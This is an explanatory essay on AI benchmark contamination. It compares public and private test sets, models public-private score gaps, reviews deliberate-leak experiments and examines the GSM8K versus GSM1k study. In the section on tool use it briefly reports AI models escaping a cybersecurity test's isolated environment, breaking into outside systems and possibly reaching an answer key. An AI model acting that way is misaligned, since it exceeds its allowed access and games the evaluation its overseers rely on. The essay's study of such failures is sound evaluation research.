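# Public and Private Benchmark Questions: Do They Show the Same AI Progress, and What Does Contamination Change?

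## Public and private test questions, and how contamination changes a trend

An AI benchmark is a set of test questions with a fixed way of marking the answers. Developers run each new model on the same benchmarks and publish the scores, and most readers take the rise from one model to the next as a measure of progress. Many of the best-known benchmarks are public, so anyone can download the questions and usually the answers. Companies that train models gather text from almost everything on the web, which can include these questions and answers. Contamination is the presence of test questions, their answers or close rewordings of them in a model's training data. It can let a model correctly answer questions it could not otherwise have solved.

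People tend to confuse two complaints about public scores. Level inflation means that scores are too high at a given date. Trend inflation means that scores climb faster than ability does, because the inflation keeps growing. A benchmark can have a lot of one without the other. Level inflation matters to a company choosing which model to buy, while trend inflation matters to anyone who wants to know how fast AI is improving.

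### From questions to a score

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide the content of a benchmark into four parts: the questions, an answer key, a rule for deciding whether a model's output matches the key, and a procedure for combining the marks on individual questions into one score. On an arithmetic test, the rule might require the last number in the reply to equal the number in the key. The procedure is usually a plain average, so 1,055 right answers out of 1,319 give a score of 80%. A coding test uses automatic tests that the model's program has to pass instead of an answer key. Differences between scores are measured in percentage points, so a rise from 40% to 50% is 10 points.

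The same model can get quite different scores on the same questions. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) list five things that affect a score: the model, the harness (the program that gives the model the questions and collects its replies), the elicitation budget (roughly, how much effort the evaluator lets the model spend), the population of questions sampled, and contamination. Comparing scores on public and hidden questions can show the effect of contamination only if the evaluator keeps the other four constant, and the choice of questions is the hardest of the four to keep constant.

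### Degrees of secrecy

The most open benchmarks have both their questions and their answers on a public website. Outsiders can rerun the test and check the marking, but nobody can withdraw the questions once they are published. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how quickly copies spread into code repositories, discussion forums and new datasets that reuse the old questions. A developer who deletes the original file from the training data may still train on a copy.

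Some publishers post the questions but withhold the answers, which *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) lists as "public without labels". This keeps the official answers out of training data but does little else to prevent contamination, because anyone who can solve the questions can write an answer key, and strong models can now do so too.

A private question has never been posted publicly, and only the evaluator and whoever runs the model during the test see it. Commercial models run on their developers' own servers, so an evaluator must send those servers every question in full. Truong and colleagues note that a server can log every word, unlike pupils in a school exam, who have limited memories. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, therefore uses the term "semi-private" in its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, for unposted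 questions that have been sent to commercial servers. The foundation requires developers to agree to retain none of the data and keeps web search off during tests, but it acknowledges that some questions may leak over time. It shares a separate, strictly private set with only a few trusted parties and uses that set to decide its competition.

According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because the model's data-retention requirement would have exposed the hidden questions. Not every publisher uses a separate word for such exposure. *AI Model Evaluations*, a catalogue of the tests run by the model-ranking company Artificial Analysis, labels a set of 120 legal tasks a "Private Dataset". The word "private" therefore doesn't always show whose servers the questions have passed through.

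Publishers can also release new questions on a schedule. A model whose training data ended in June cannot have trained on a question that first appeared in August. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a question's freshness therefore depends on the model being tested. The same August question is stale for a model trained through October. An evaluator can use a dated split to compare a model's score on questions older than the end of its training data with its score on newer ones. But scores become harder to compare over time, because a model tested in March and a model tested in September answer different questions. If the September questions are easier, the trend line can rise even if the models have not improved.

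Many benchmarks combine these arrangements. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal questions, has a released part, a held-out part, and a reserve of 672 questions that will replace the held-out part if it leaks.

Private tests are harder to trust because outsiders cannot rerun them or check their answer keys for mistakes, and the company that runs a test may have customers among the companies it ranks. Truong and colleagues propose keeping the content private but publishing what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. That seems right, though readers would still have to trust the publisher to report the scores accurately.

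### How a public score gets inflated

The standard example of contamination is training data that contains verbatim copies of test questions and answers. Developers look for these copies by searching for long runs of identical words. Such searches miss rewordings and translations, but experiments with deliberate leaks have found that training on those also raises scores. On coding benchmarks, the leaked material may be the reference solution or the hidden tests used to grade the program. A model that has trained on the hidden tests can write code that passes them, whether or not the code solves the problem.

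A benchmark can be contaminated even if the test never leaks. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private benchmark in clinical genomics whose authors wrote the questions from published case reports. Nobody posted the questions, but the case reports are in ordinary web crawls, so a model can recall the answers from them. Forecasting questions have a similar problem when the training data extends past the date of the event.

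Benchmark-targeted training, often called "benchmaxxing", is training on material that resembles a benchmark but does not contain its test questions. For example, a developer can write thousands of puzzles in the same format and reward the model for solving them. Outsiders would find this hard to prove. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested it as a possible reason for the strong result of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, since Anthropic developed the model after the format had become public. The site was speculating, and it acknowledged that the timing does not show training on the actual tasks. A reader could also fairly argue that practice on a kind of problem is just learning. Whether such practice inflates a score depends on what the reader thinks the score measures.

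Repeated selection can inflate a benchmark score without any change to the training data. Jarmak describes how a team tries a change, keeps it if the public score rises, drops it if the score falls, and over many rounds fits its system to the quirks of one set of questions. Picking the best of many finished versions has the same effect. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, and published only the strongest. Suppose that 27 versions are equally good and that luck moves each score independently, with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest score will be about 4 points above their true level. Hiding the questions does not prevent this if the developer still gets a score after every try.

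Finally, a model with tools can find the answers while it takes the test. It may find the benchmark through a web search, or find the commit that fixed the bug in a code project's history. Cutting the network connection stops the web search, but the project history is inside the test environment, so evaluators also have to remove the fix from it before the test starts. Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into outside systems. Angulo and colleagues note that published accounts differ on whether the break-in reached an answer key. They also conclude that lookup happens during individual runs of a test, so no benchmark author can certify in advance that a score will be free of it.

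Their central claim is that a private test set closes only one of these routes, the one where the question itself gets into the training data. This is right, and it means that anybody who compares public with private scores will miss whatever raises both equally. If benchmark-targeted training adds 10 points on the public questions and 10 points on private questions of the same form, the two scores will still agree, but both will overstate what the model can do with problems of any other form.

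### A simple model of the gap

A little bookkeeping makes the comparison precise. Let ability mean the score that a model would get on the public questions if neither it nor its developer had ever met them. Then:

public score = ability + contamination effect

private score = ability − difficulty difference

The contamination effect covers everything that works on the public questions alone. The difficulty difference is the number of points by which the private set is harder, and it is negative if the private set is easier. Subtract the second line from the first and ability drops out:

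public-private gap = contamination effect + difficulty difference

A gap between public and private scores at a single date therefore proves less than people often assume. Jarmak calls it the inflation gap and warns that it mixes direct exposure with familiarity and repeated selection, and that a difference in difficulty alone can produce a gap. ARC Prize Foundation describes the public tasks as easier than the semi-private ones in ARC-AGI-1 but harder in ARC-AGI-3, so an uncontaminated model should score lower on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3.

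Researchers can limit or estimate the difference in difficulty between public and private questions. *NitiBench+* drew its released and held-out parts from one pool of questions so that they would be alike. Other researchers write a matched copy, a new set of questions with the same form and difficulty as an existing benchmark. Jarmak describes work by Haimes and colleagues, who built such a copy of a public question-answering test and checked its similarity in four statistical tests before using it. Of the 20 models tested, some still scored as much as 16 points higher on the public version. If an older model's training ended before anybody posted the questions, contamination should have almost no effect on its scores, so the gap between its public and private scores directly estimates the difference in difficulty.

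Trends are easier than levels in one respect. Suppose that the evaluator keeps the same two sets of questions for years and that the difficulty difference stays constant, whatever it is. Then it cancels when we subtract one year's gap from another's:

change in gap = change in contamination effect

So an evaluator can measure trend inflation without knowing how much harder the private set is. In the invented example below, ability rises from 40 to 60 over three years, and the private set is 5 points harder than the public one. The example includes two possible histories of contamination.

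| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Private score | 35 | 45 | 55 |
| Public score, constant effect of 8 | 48 | 58 | 68 |
| Gap | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Public score, effect of 2, then 8, then 14 | 42 | 58 | 74 |
| Gap | 7 | 13 | 19 |

With the constant effect, every public score is 8 points too high, but the slope is correct at 10 points a year. With the growing effect, the public score rises 16 points a year while ability rises 10, and the gap widens by the extra 6 points each year. In year 2, both cases have a public score of 58 and a gap of 13, so a comparison made only in that year could not tell them apart.

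The difference matters for forecasts. A reader who extends the inflated line from year 3 would expect a score of 90 within one more year, but at the real pace of improvement, ability would take three more years to reach that level.

The top-scoring model changes from year to year, and so does its developer. Jarmak insists that evaluators measure the gap between public and private scores separately for each model, because models vary a great deal in their exposure to the questions. A widening gap at the top might mean that contamination is getting worse everywhere, or only that a developer that filters its data less carefully has taken the lead.

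### Why ceilings get in the way

Contamination cancels out of a trend only if it adds the same number of points to each score, which it can't do near 100%. For example, a model might have memorised a fifth of the public questions and always get those right, while performing at its true ability on the rest. If its ability is 40%, its public score is 20 + 0.8 × 40 = 52%, which is 12 points too high. At an ability of 60% the public score is 68%, or 8 points too high, and at 90% it is 92%, only 2 points too high. The public score rises by 40 points while ability rises by 50, so in this case memorising a constant share of the questions makes progress look slower than it was.

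Score gaps caused by differences in difficulty shrink in the same way. Suppose an uncontaminated model scores 50% on the private set and 62% on an easier public one. If the public questions stay easier by the same amount in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones), a better model that scores 90% on the private set will score about 94% on the public set. The gap shrinks from 12 points to 4 without any contamination. It also shrinks when scores are near the bottom of the scale.

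One remedy is to compare ability estimates on a log-odds scale instead of percentages. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with public and private questions, does this for 47 model configurations. The public and private estimates correlate at about 0.97, and no model stands out with an inflated public result. That is decent evidence that none of the 47 gained much more than the others from the public questions. The method is less able to detect inflation that all models share. If an evaluator estimates each question's difficulty from those same models' answers, questions that every model has memorised will look easy.

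A gap may also narrow because the hidden questions have leaked and contamination has inflated the private score. ARC Prize Foundation watches the gap between its public and semi-private tasks for this reason and treats narrowing as a possible sign of exposure, although a narrowing gap could also be good news.

### How large a gap has to be

Every score contains luck, because another draw of questions would have given a slightly different number. The standard error measures the typical size of that luck. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the rule for the difference between two scores from separate samples: square the two standard errors, add them, take the root. For one model on a public set of n₁ questions and a private set of n₂, with about the same share right on both, this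 makes

standard error of the gap = √( p(1 − p)/n₁ + p(1 − p)/n₂ )

GSM8K is a public test of 1,319 school arithmetic problems, and GSM1k is an unpublished test of 1,205 problems written to match it. If a model gets 80% right on both, the standard error of the gap between its scores is √(0.16/1,319 + 0.16/1,205) = 0.016, or 1.6 points. The usual 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, so a gap of less than about 3 points could easily be chance. With two sets of 50 questions and 50% correct on each, the standard error is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10, or 10 points, so even a 15-point gap would be weak evidence of a real difference.

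The formula agrees with published figures. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports that Mixtral-8x22B scored 76.7% on GSM8K and 74.8% on GSM1k, a gap of 1.138 standard errors. The formula gives a standard error of 1.7 points for this gap, which makes it about 1.1 standard errors.

Trend inflation is harder to detect than level inflation because measuring it requires comparing two gaps, and both are noisy. If the two gaps are independent, the standard error of the change is about 1.4 times that of a single gap. In the invented example above, the gap grew by 12 points in two years with scores around 50%. With 50 questions in each set, that change would have a standard error of 14 points, which is larger than the change itself. An evaluator would need roughly 280 questions in each set for 12 points to equal two standard errors. Hidden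 sets are often smaller than that. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists 120 semi-private tasks for ARC-AGI-2, so a score of 50% there has a standard error of 4.6 points, and a gap between two such scores would have a larger one. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation of how developers respond to leaderboards, holding out a tenth of the questions makes the hidden score about three times as noisy as a score on all of them.

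Evaluators can reduce some of this noise by giving two models the same questions and comparing their results question by question, which cancels much of the luck in the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this pairing, together with averaging over repeated answers, can considerably shrink the smallest detectable difference. Pairing helps measure how the gap between public and private scores changes from an old model to a new one, if both models are run on both sets. It does little for measuring a single model's gap, because the public and private questions are different by design.

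Published standard errors are also often too small, because the formula assumes independent questions and benchmarks often contain clusters, such as several questions about one passage or several attempts at one question. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such calculations, cites work in which allowing for clusters more than tripled the standard errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. At 50%, the true standard error is double the reported one, and the 1.6 points for the arithmetic tests would become 3.2.

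*MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use software tools, released 500 tasks and held back another 500. Most models did better on the public half, with gaps between public and private scores ranging from −0.8 to +9.6 points. For sets of that size, the formula gives a standard error of at most 3.2 points, so the largest gaps are hard to attribute to luck, but the average gap of 3.8 points for open-source models could be luck. All the models took the same two sets of tasks, so a slightly easier public half would raise every gap, perhaps by about 4 points. That would not so easily explain the differences between developers, with average gaps of +8.4 for OpenAI's models, +5.2 for Google's and +4.8 for Anthropic's. *MCP-Atlas* calls the pattern an audit signal but does not call it evidence of contamination. A stronger conclusion would be hard to support, because there are only a few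 models from each company and some may simply suit the tools that are common in the public half.

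## Experiments that put test questions into training on purpose

The uneven gaps on *MCP-Atlas* were hard to interpret because outsiders do not know what each company's models trained on. Researchers who train their own models can avoid this problem by deliberately leaking test questions into the training data. They usually split a benchmark at random, leak only one part, and compare the model's scores on the two parts. Because the split is random, any difference larger than chance would explain is an effect of the leak.

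### Copies, model size and forgetting

Developers' early estimates of how much contamination raises scores differed widely. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024), Meta estimated that it may have raised Llama 3's score on one benchmark by up to 14 points, while OpenAI concluded that it had very little effect on GPT-4's reported results. To measure the effect directly, Bordt and colleagues trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch and inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into the training text, with between 4 and 144 copies of each question. A model with 350 million parameters scored 45% on questions left out of its training text, 56% on questions included four times, and over 95% on questions included 144 times.

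Larger models gained more from the same number of leaked copies. With 7 billion tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of one), four copies of the test questions raised the score of a 124-million-parameter model by 5 points and that of the 1.6-billion-parameter model by 20. Training on more text reduced the gain. Researchers often compare the amount of training text with the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 finding that about 20 tokens per parameter produces the best model for a given computing budget. At twice that amount, 12 copies raised the smallest model's score by 18 points, and at 15 times that amount they had no measurable effect.

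The reason is that models forget leaked questions as they train on more text. In another run, Bordt and colleagues leaked questions only during the second Chinchilla length. After one more length of clean text, every number of copies still raised the score. After five lengths, even 144 copies gave no measurable advantage. Similarly, inserting four copies of several benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo-7B, a larger open model, raised its scores by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain vanished during the next 13% of the remaining training, leaving about 2 points.

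Many current models train for far longer than the Chinchilla rule suggests, so a few stray copies of test questions in an old web crawl probably do little harm. But copies that recur throughout training can still raise scores. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about seven times the Chinchilla length and spread the leaked questions evenly over the whole run. At the end, four copies raised the score by about 1 point, while 144 copies raised it by 19. Models also need a long stretch of fresh text after a leak to forget it, and they don't get this when test questions enter the last stages of training, where developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason.

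### When the model has to write out the answer

A model needs only a slight preference for the right option to answer a multiple-choice question, but to write out a solution it has to stay on track for tens or hundreds of tokens. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added between 1 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which consists of competition problems with written solutions, to the training data. Their models had 34 to 344 million parameters and trained for one Chinchilla length. With 10 copies or fewer, scores stayed close to those of clean models, but at about 100 copies they jumped to near the maximum. In the earlier experiment, the 350-million-parameter model gained 11 points from four copies of multiple-choice questions.

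A hundred copies is a lot of text for models this small. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies make up about 2% of the largest model's training text and about 20% of the smallest one's. A model that trains on 15 trillion tokens would need more than 200,000 copies to reach 2%, so the threshold of 100 shouldn't be applied to commercial models.

These small models had learned little beyond the text of the solutions. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the models' scores fell to practically zero, no matter how many copies they had trained on. But clean models of this size also score practically zero on MATH, so these models had hardly any mathematical ability for the leaked problems to build on. A more capable model might still learn something useful from them.

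A single copy had no visible effect on scores, but it improved the models' predictions of the test solutions. For almost all the models, the prediction error fell below the lowest value that Schaeffer and colleagues expected from clean training with unlimited computing power. They extrapolated that value from five small models, so I would not rely on it.

Later training can hide or remove the effect. Training on fresh text weakened it, as in the multiple-choice experiments. The researchers also fine-tuned the models, training them further on a small set of chosen examples, in this case MATH's official practice problems. Afterwards, models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test predicted its solutions better, while models that had seen more predicted them worse because they lost some of what they had memorised. If a test score drops after fine-tuning, the effect of contamination may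 therefore be fading.

Contaminated models also did worse when their output was more random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At 0, the model always picks the most likely next token, and higher values let it pick less likely ones. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by up to a factor of 40. The drop was larger for longer solutions. With 316 copies in the training data, the largest model lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens.

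Simple arithmetic explains why. Suppose that the model's average loss per token is E, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the next memorised token. The chance of reproducing a solution of T tokens is then about

P(T) = e^(−E·T)

With E = 0.01, that is 37% for 100 tokens and 2% for 400. In practice the loss usually falls along the solution, because each correct token makes the next one easier to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues model the loss at position t as

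loss(t) = E + A·t^(−α)

If E is practically zero and α is above 1, the losses add up to a finite total however long the solution is, and the model can reproduce long solutions reliably. In their approximation, temperature divides α, so a high enough temperature brings α back below 1. They suggest testing models at several temperatures as an easy check for memorisation that would need no access to the training data. The check needs to be tried on larger models before anyone relies on it.

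### Short facts survive rewording

Rewording the questions does not always remove the effect. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built 2,048 new programming tasks, each missing one detail that the model must pick from four options. For example, a task might ask for all records whose value is at least some threshold, with 3, 5, 7 and 9 as the options. A private registry links an arbitrary code in the task to the right option. The task itself does not reveal this link, so a model that has never seen the link can only guess and will be right about 25% of the time.

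Singh tested two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, in two programming languages. For each combination of model and language, he trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that modify a model while its original parameters stay fixed. He trained adapter A on the registry entries for half of the tasks and adapter B on the entries for the other half. Every task therefore has one score from an adapter trained on its answer and one from an adapter given the same amount of training on other answers. Comparing the two scores controls for differences in difficulty between tasks and for any general benefit of the extra training.

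| Model and language | Answer not leaked | Answer leaked | Effect (points) | Effect after rewording | Effect after renaming the data fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 | +3.21 | +3.28 |
| Mistral, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 | +7.50 | +2.80 |
| Gemma, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 | +10.31 | +5.60 |
| Gemma, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 | +4.09 | +4.51 |

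Luck cannot easily explain any of the 12 effects. The arbitrary code stays in every version of the task, which helps explain why the effects survive rewording. The result is still a reason for caution about reworded copies of public benchmarks, which detect a model that memorised whole solutions word for word but can miss one that has linked the right answer to a name or an unusual number.

The sizes of these effects don't show how much leaks would raise scores on real benchmarks. Singh trained each adapter on every leaked fact 64 times, 32 times in each of two formats, and tested it straight afterwards, without a long stretch of training on new text that could make it forget. This was fine-tuning, and the same facts scattered through pre-training (the long first stage of training on general text) might have had a smaller effect. He also ran the adapters at between 28% and 44% of full strength,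 and a different setting would presumably have changed the results. Perfect recall would have added 75 points. These answers could only be remembered, whereas a capable model can work out the answers to many real test questions without having seen them, and a leak adds nothing on those.

### Duplicates in meaning

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates of test questions, which word-matching searches miss. They counted a training example as a semantic duplicate if it stated the same task as a test question, stated a more general version of that task, or gave the key idea for solving it. They call contamination by such examples "soft".

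The researchers first searched for duplicates of test questions in all of Olmo 3's later training data and a 1% sample of its pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. They used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. For each test question, they took 100 close matches from each of five datasets and had one of Google's Gemini models judge whether each was a duplicate. A stronger Gemini model then rechecked the matches judged to be duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, and for 100% of those in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

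Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, since they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. False alarms, however, can inflate them. When the researchers checked 190 pairs by hand, they found that the first judge had wrongly labeled up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates as duplicates. Without the second check, that rate could produce about five false alarms in every hundred candidates, enough to give nearly any question an apparent duplicate. When they looked only at each problem's closest match, they found duplicates for 28% of the CodeForces problems.

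The 100% for MBPP also depends on what counts as contamination. One of the exercises is to flatten a nested list, and the matching training example is a routine that flattens nested lists. Any large collection of Python code will contain several such routines. I find it hard to call this a leak, but it does mean that a high score on MBPP is weak evidence that a model can write programs unlike those it trained on.

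The data for one of Olmo 3's last training stages also contained verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed this. An earlier version of the study, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), reported the share as 70%.

### Gains on questions that never leaked

Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. The training data was either exact copies or reworked versions of the questions, with solutions written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested each model on a related benchmark: detective stories for models trained on MuSR (a test of reasoning over long stories), science questions for those trained on ZebraLogic, and HumanEval (another set of Python exercises) for those trained on MBPP. The table shows how many points each score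 changed after fine-tuning. Where they tried several kinds of rewording, the table shows the one with the highest score on the half used for training.

| Benchmark and training material | Leaked half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, reworked versions | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
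| ZebraLogic, reworked versions | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, reworked versions | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 22 points on questions it had not seen in any wording, but it did not improve on detective stories. Spiesberger and colleagues call such gains "shallow generalization". The pattern is clearest on MuSR and much weaker elsewhere. On ZebraLogic, training on reworked puzzles did not help, and one heavily altered version lowered scores by almost 9 points. On MBPP, the gain carried over to HumanEval, which looks more like ordinary learning of Python.

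The flat results on related benchmarks are also weaker evidence than they seem. Olmo 3 answered 28% of the detective questions correctly, and guessing would get about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. Science questions are also not much like logic puzzles. Part of the MuSR gain may come from Claude's worked solutions, since a better teacher model led to larger gains.

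A further experiment used a lower rate of contamination. The researchers estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test question. To match that rate for MuSR, they mixed 500 reworked versions of 125 questions into 9,500 ordinary examples. After ten passes through this mixture, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 questions than the same models trained on clean data.

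That is a sizeable effect, but the amount of contamination was higher than "realistic" suggests. One kind of puzzle made up 5% of the training examples, and the researchers had found nothing like MuSR in the parts of Olmo 3's data that they searched. For Olmo 3 itself, the difference appeared only late in training, and part of it arose because the clean model fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. The contaminated model scored about 5 points above the clean model's fifth-pass score.

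Even so, the spill-over is a problem for anyone who uses a private split to check a public one. In terms of the earlier bookkeeping:

public score = ability + contamination effect + spill-over

private score = ability + spill-over − difficulty difference

Training on public questions can also raise scores on private ones, so the gap between the two scores can understate the inflation. After the model trained on exact copies of half of MuSR, both of its scores were more than 21 points higher than before, but the gap between them was 0.6 points.

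This leaves benchmark builders with a trade-off. Drawing the public and private questions at random from one pool, as *NitiBench+* did, makes the two sets equally difficult but also as alike as possible, so more of what a model learns from one will help on the other. Private questions from a different source would reduce this effect, but then nobody would know how much of the gap between public and private scores came from a difference in difficulty.

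### Practice on the type of test

Spill-over does not require any leaked question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied the effect of benchmark-targeted training, such as adding sets of multiple-choice questions to the training data. They compared 56 open models from before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to report such practices. To separate this from the effect of larger training runs, they fitted the equation

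score = α·max(0, log C − c) + θ·N + r

Here C is the computing power used in pre-training, c is the point at which scores start to rise, r is the score from guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same computing power. It was 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic.

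Next, the researchers gave all 56 models the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones much less, which left the newer models with a small advantage that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also recreated the advantage by giving the extra training to only some of the older models.

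Some of the arithmetic advantage may have been real learning, since a model trained on 600,000 maths problems learns maths as well as the format of a test. Real learning is a less likely explanation for the multiple-choice results. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no apparent advantage under the usual scoring, which compares the probabilities a model gives to each full answer. They did have an advantage when the researchers presented the same questions in MMLU's format. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple-choice tests.

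This is trend inflation, at least for readers who take MMLU as a measure of knowledge, and a private copy of MMLU would probably have shown the same rise. But the inflation affects only progress at equal computing power; larger training runs still raised scores after all the models had been trained on practice questions. The models were also small by today's standards, with at most 70 billion parameters.

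### What a gap of zero proves

Developers often report that they removed test questions from the training data, but a small public-private gap does not confirm that the removal worked. Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filters, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Olmo team, on the duplicates they had found. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and all the filters combined removed 11% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. The filters are built to catch near-verbatim copies. In the MBPP experiment, training on such copies of half the questions left a gap of 14 points between the leaked half and the other half. Training on reworked versions left a gap of only 1.5 points, well within the noise, while the score on the unleaked half rose by 7 points. Filtering can therefore close the gap and leave much of the inflation in place, though the gain on HumanEval suggests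 that part of the 7-point rise was real skill.

If the public and private sets are both large and equally difficult, a gap of zero between a model's scores on them is good evidence that it has no special advantage on the public questions. This holds even if the model once trained on those questions, because contamination it has completely forgotten no longer raises its score. However, a gap of zero does not rule out spill-over, where training on the public questions raises scores on the private ones just as much.

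Detecting spill-over requires a different kind of test. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting the main benchmark alongside a related one on which the model scores well above chance. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same practice before comparing them. This is expensive and requires suitable practice material and access to either the models' parameters or a fine-tuning service.

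The effect on trends depends on whether the spill-over grows from one generation of models to the next. Longer training dilutes a fixed number of stray copies, but it may not dilute semantic duplicates, because people keep writing new versions of the same exercises and larger collections of text will contain more of them. Developers now also produce reworded training material in bulk, which could raise the share of semantic duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that this accounts for part of the recent rise in reasoning scores, but they tested only a few models of similar size and did not measure spill-over across generations.

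## GSM8K and the unpublished copy written to check it

Outsiders can't control what a commercial model trains on, so to check it they need unpublished questions that closely match the public ones. In 2024, the data company Scale AI paid people to write such a set for GSM8K, about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI had published in 2021. In a typical problem, a man sends a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the task is to calculate how many pages he writes in a year. By June 2024 the top models were scoring above 95% on GSM8K, and many people suspected that some of these models had been trained on the answers.

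*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* describes the new set, GSM1k, and compares 63 models' scores on it with their scores on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems.

### Writing 1,205 problems of the same difficulty

Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other annotators then solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and the team threw out any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed the quality checks. Their answers tended to be slightly larger numbers than GSM8K's, and models make more mistakes with large numbers, so the team dropped another 170 to make the answers similar in size to GSM8K's. The team paid the annotators about $180,000, or roughly $150 for each problem in the final set.

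The team then checked the match in three ways. In the first check, 19 new annotators saw sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and earned a reward for identifying the GSM1k problem. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, while random guessing would succeed in 20%. The difference is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

In the second check, 14 annotators solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, which the team took as a sign that GSM1k is comparable in difficulty and perhaps slightly easier. But individual results varied by about one problem either way, so with 14 people the standard error of the difference is around 0.4, and GSM1k could also be slightly harder.

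The third check used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K. This is in principle the most direct check of difficulty, but the largest version of GPT-2 scored 0.9% on GSM8K and 0.7% on GSM1k, which is too low to show which set is harder.

These checks could have missed a difference in difficulty of a point or two. *Excess Separability* (2026) similarly argues that a score gap between the two sets may come from imperfect matching or from a model's familiarity with GSM8K's style. It proposes testing whether surface features alone can separate the two sets. Accuracy near 50% would mean the matching had worked.

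### Which models scored lower on the new problems

Most models did better on the public set. The average gap was 2.1 points, and the largest was 8.0, for Yi-6B-Chat. For 17 of the 63 models, the public score was higher by more than 1.96 standard errors. If the sets were equally hard and only chance separated the scores, one or two such gaps would be normal.

The table shows the average gap for each model family. In the main test, the prompt began with five worked examples from GSM8K's practice problems. The second prompt used examples from elsewhere and a slightly different answer format.

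| Family | Models | Range of gaps (points) | Average gap | Average gap, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi (Microsoft) | 6 | +1.1 to +6.3 | +3.8 | +2.3 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 4 | +1.1 to +6.2 | +3.5 | +0.3 |
| Mistral | 10 | −0.1 to +3.5 | +2.3 | +0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 4 | −1.2 to +0.9 | +0.1 | −1.2 |
| Gemini (Google) | 4 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −0.7 | +0.9 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 4 | −2.2 to +0.9 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

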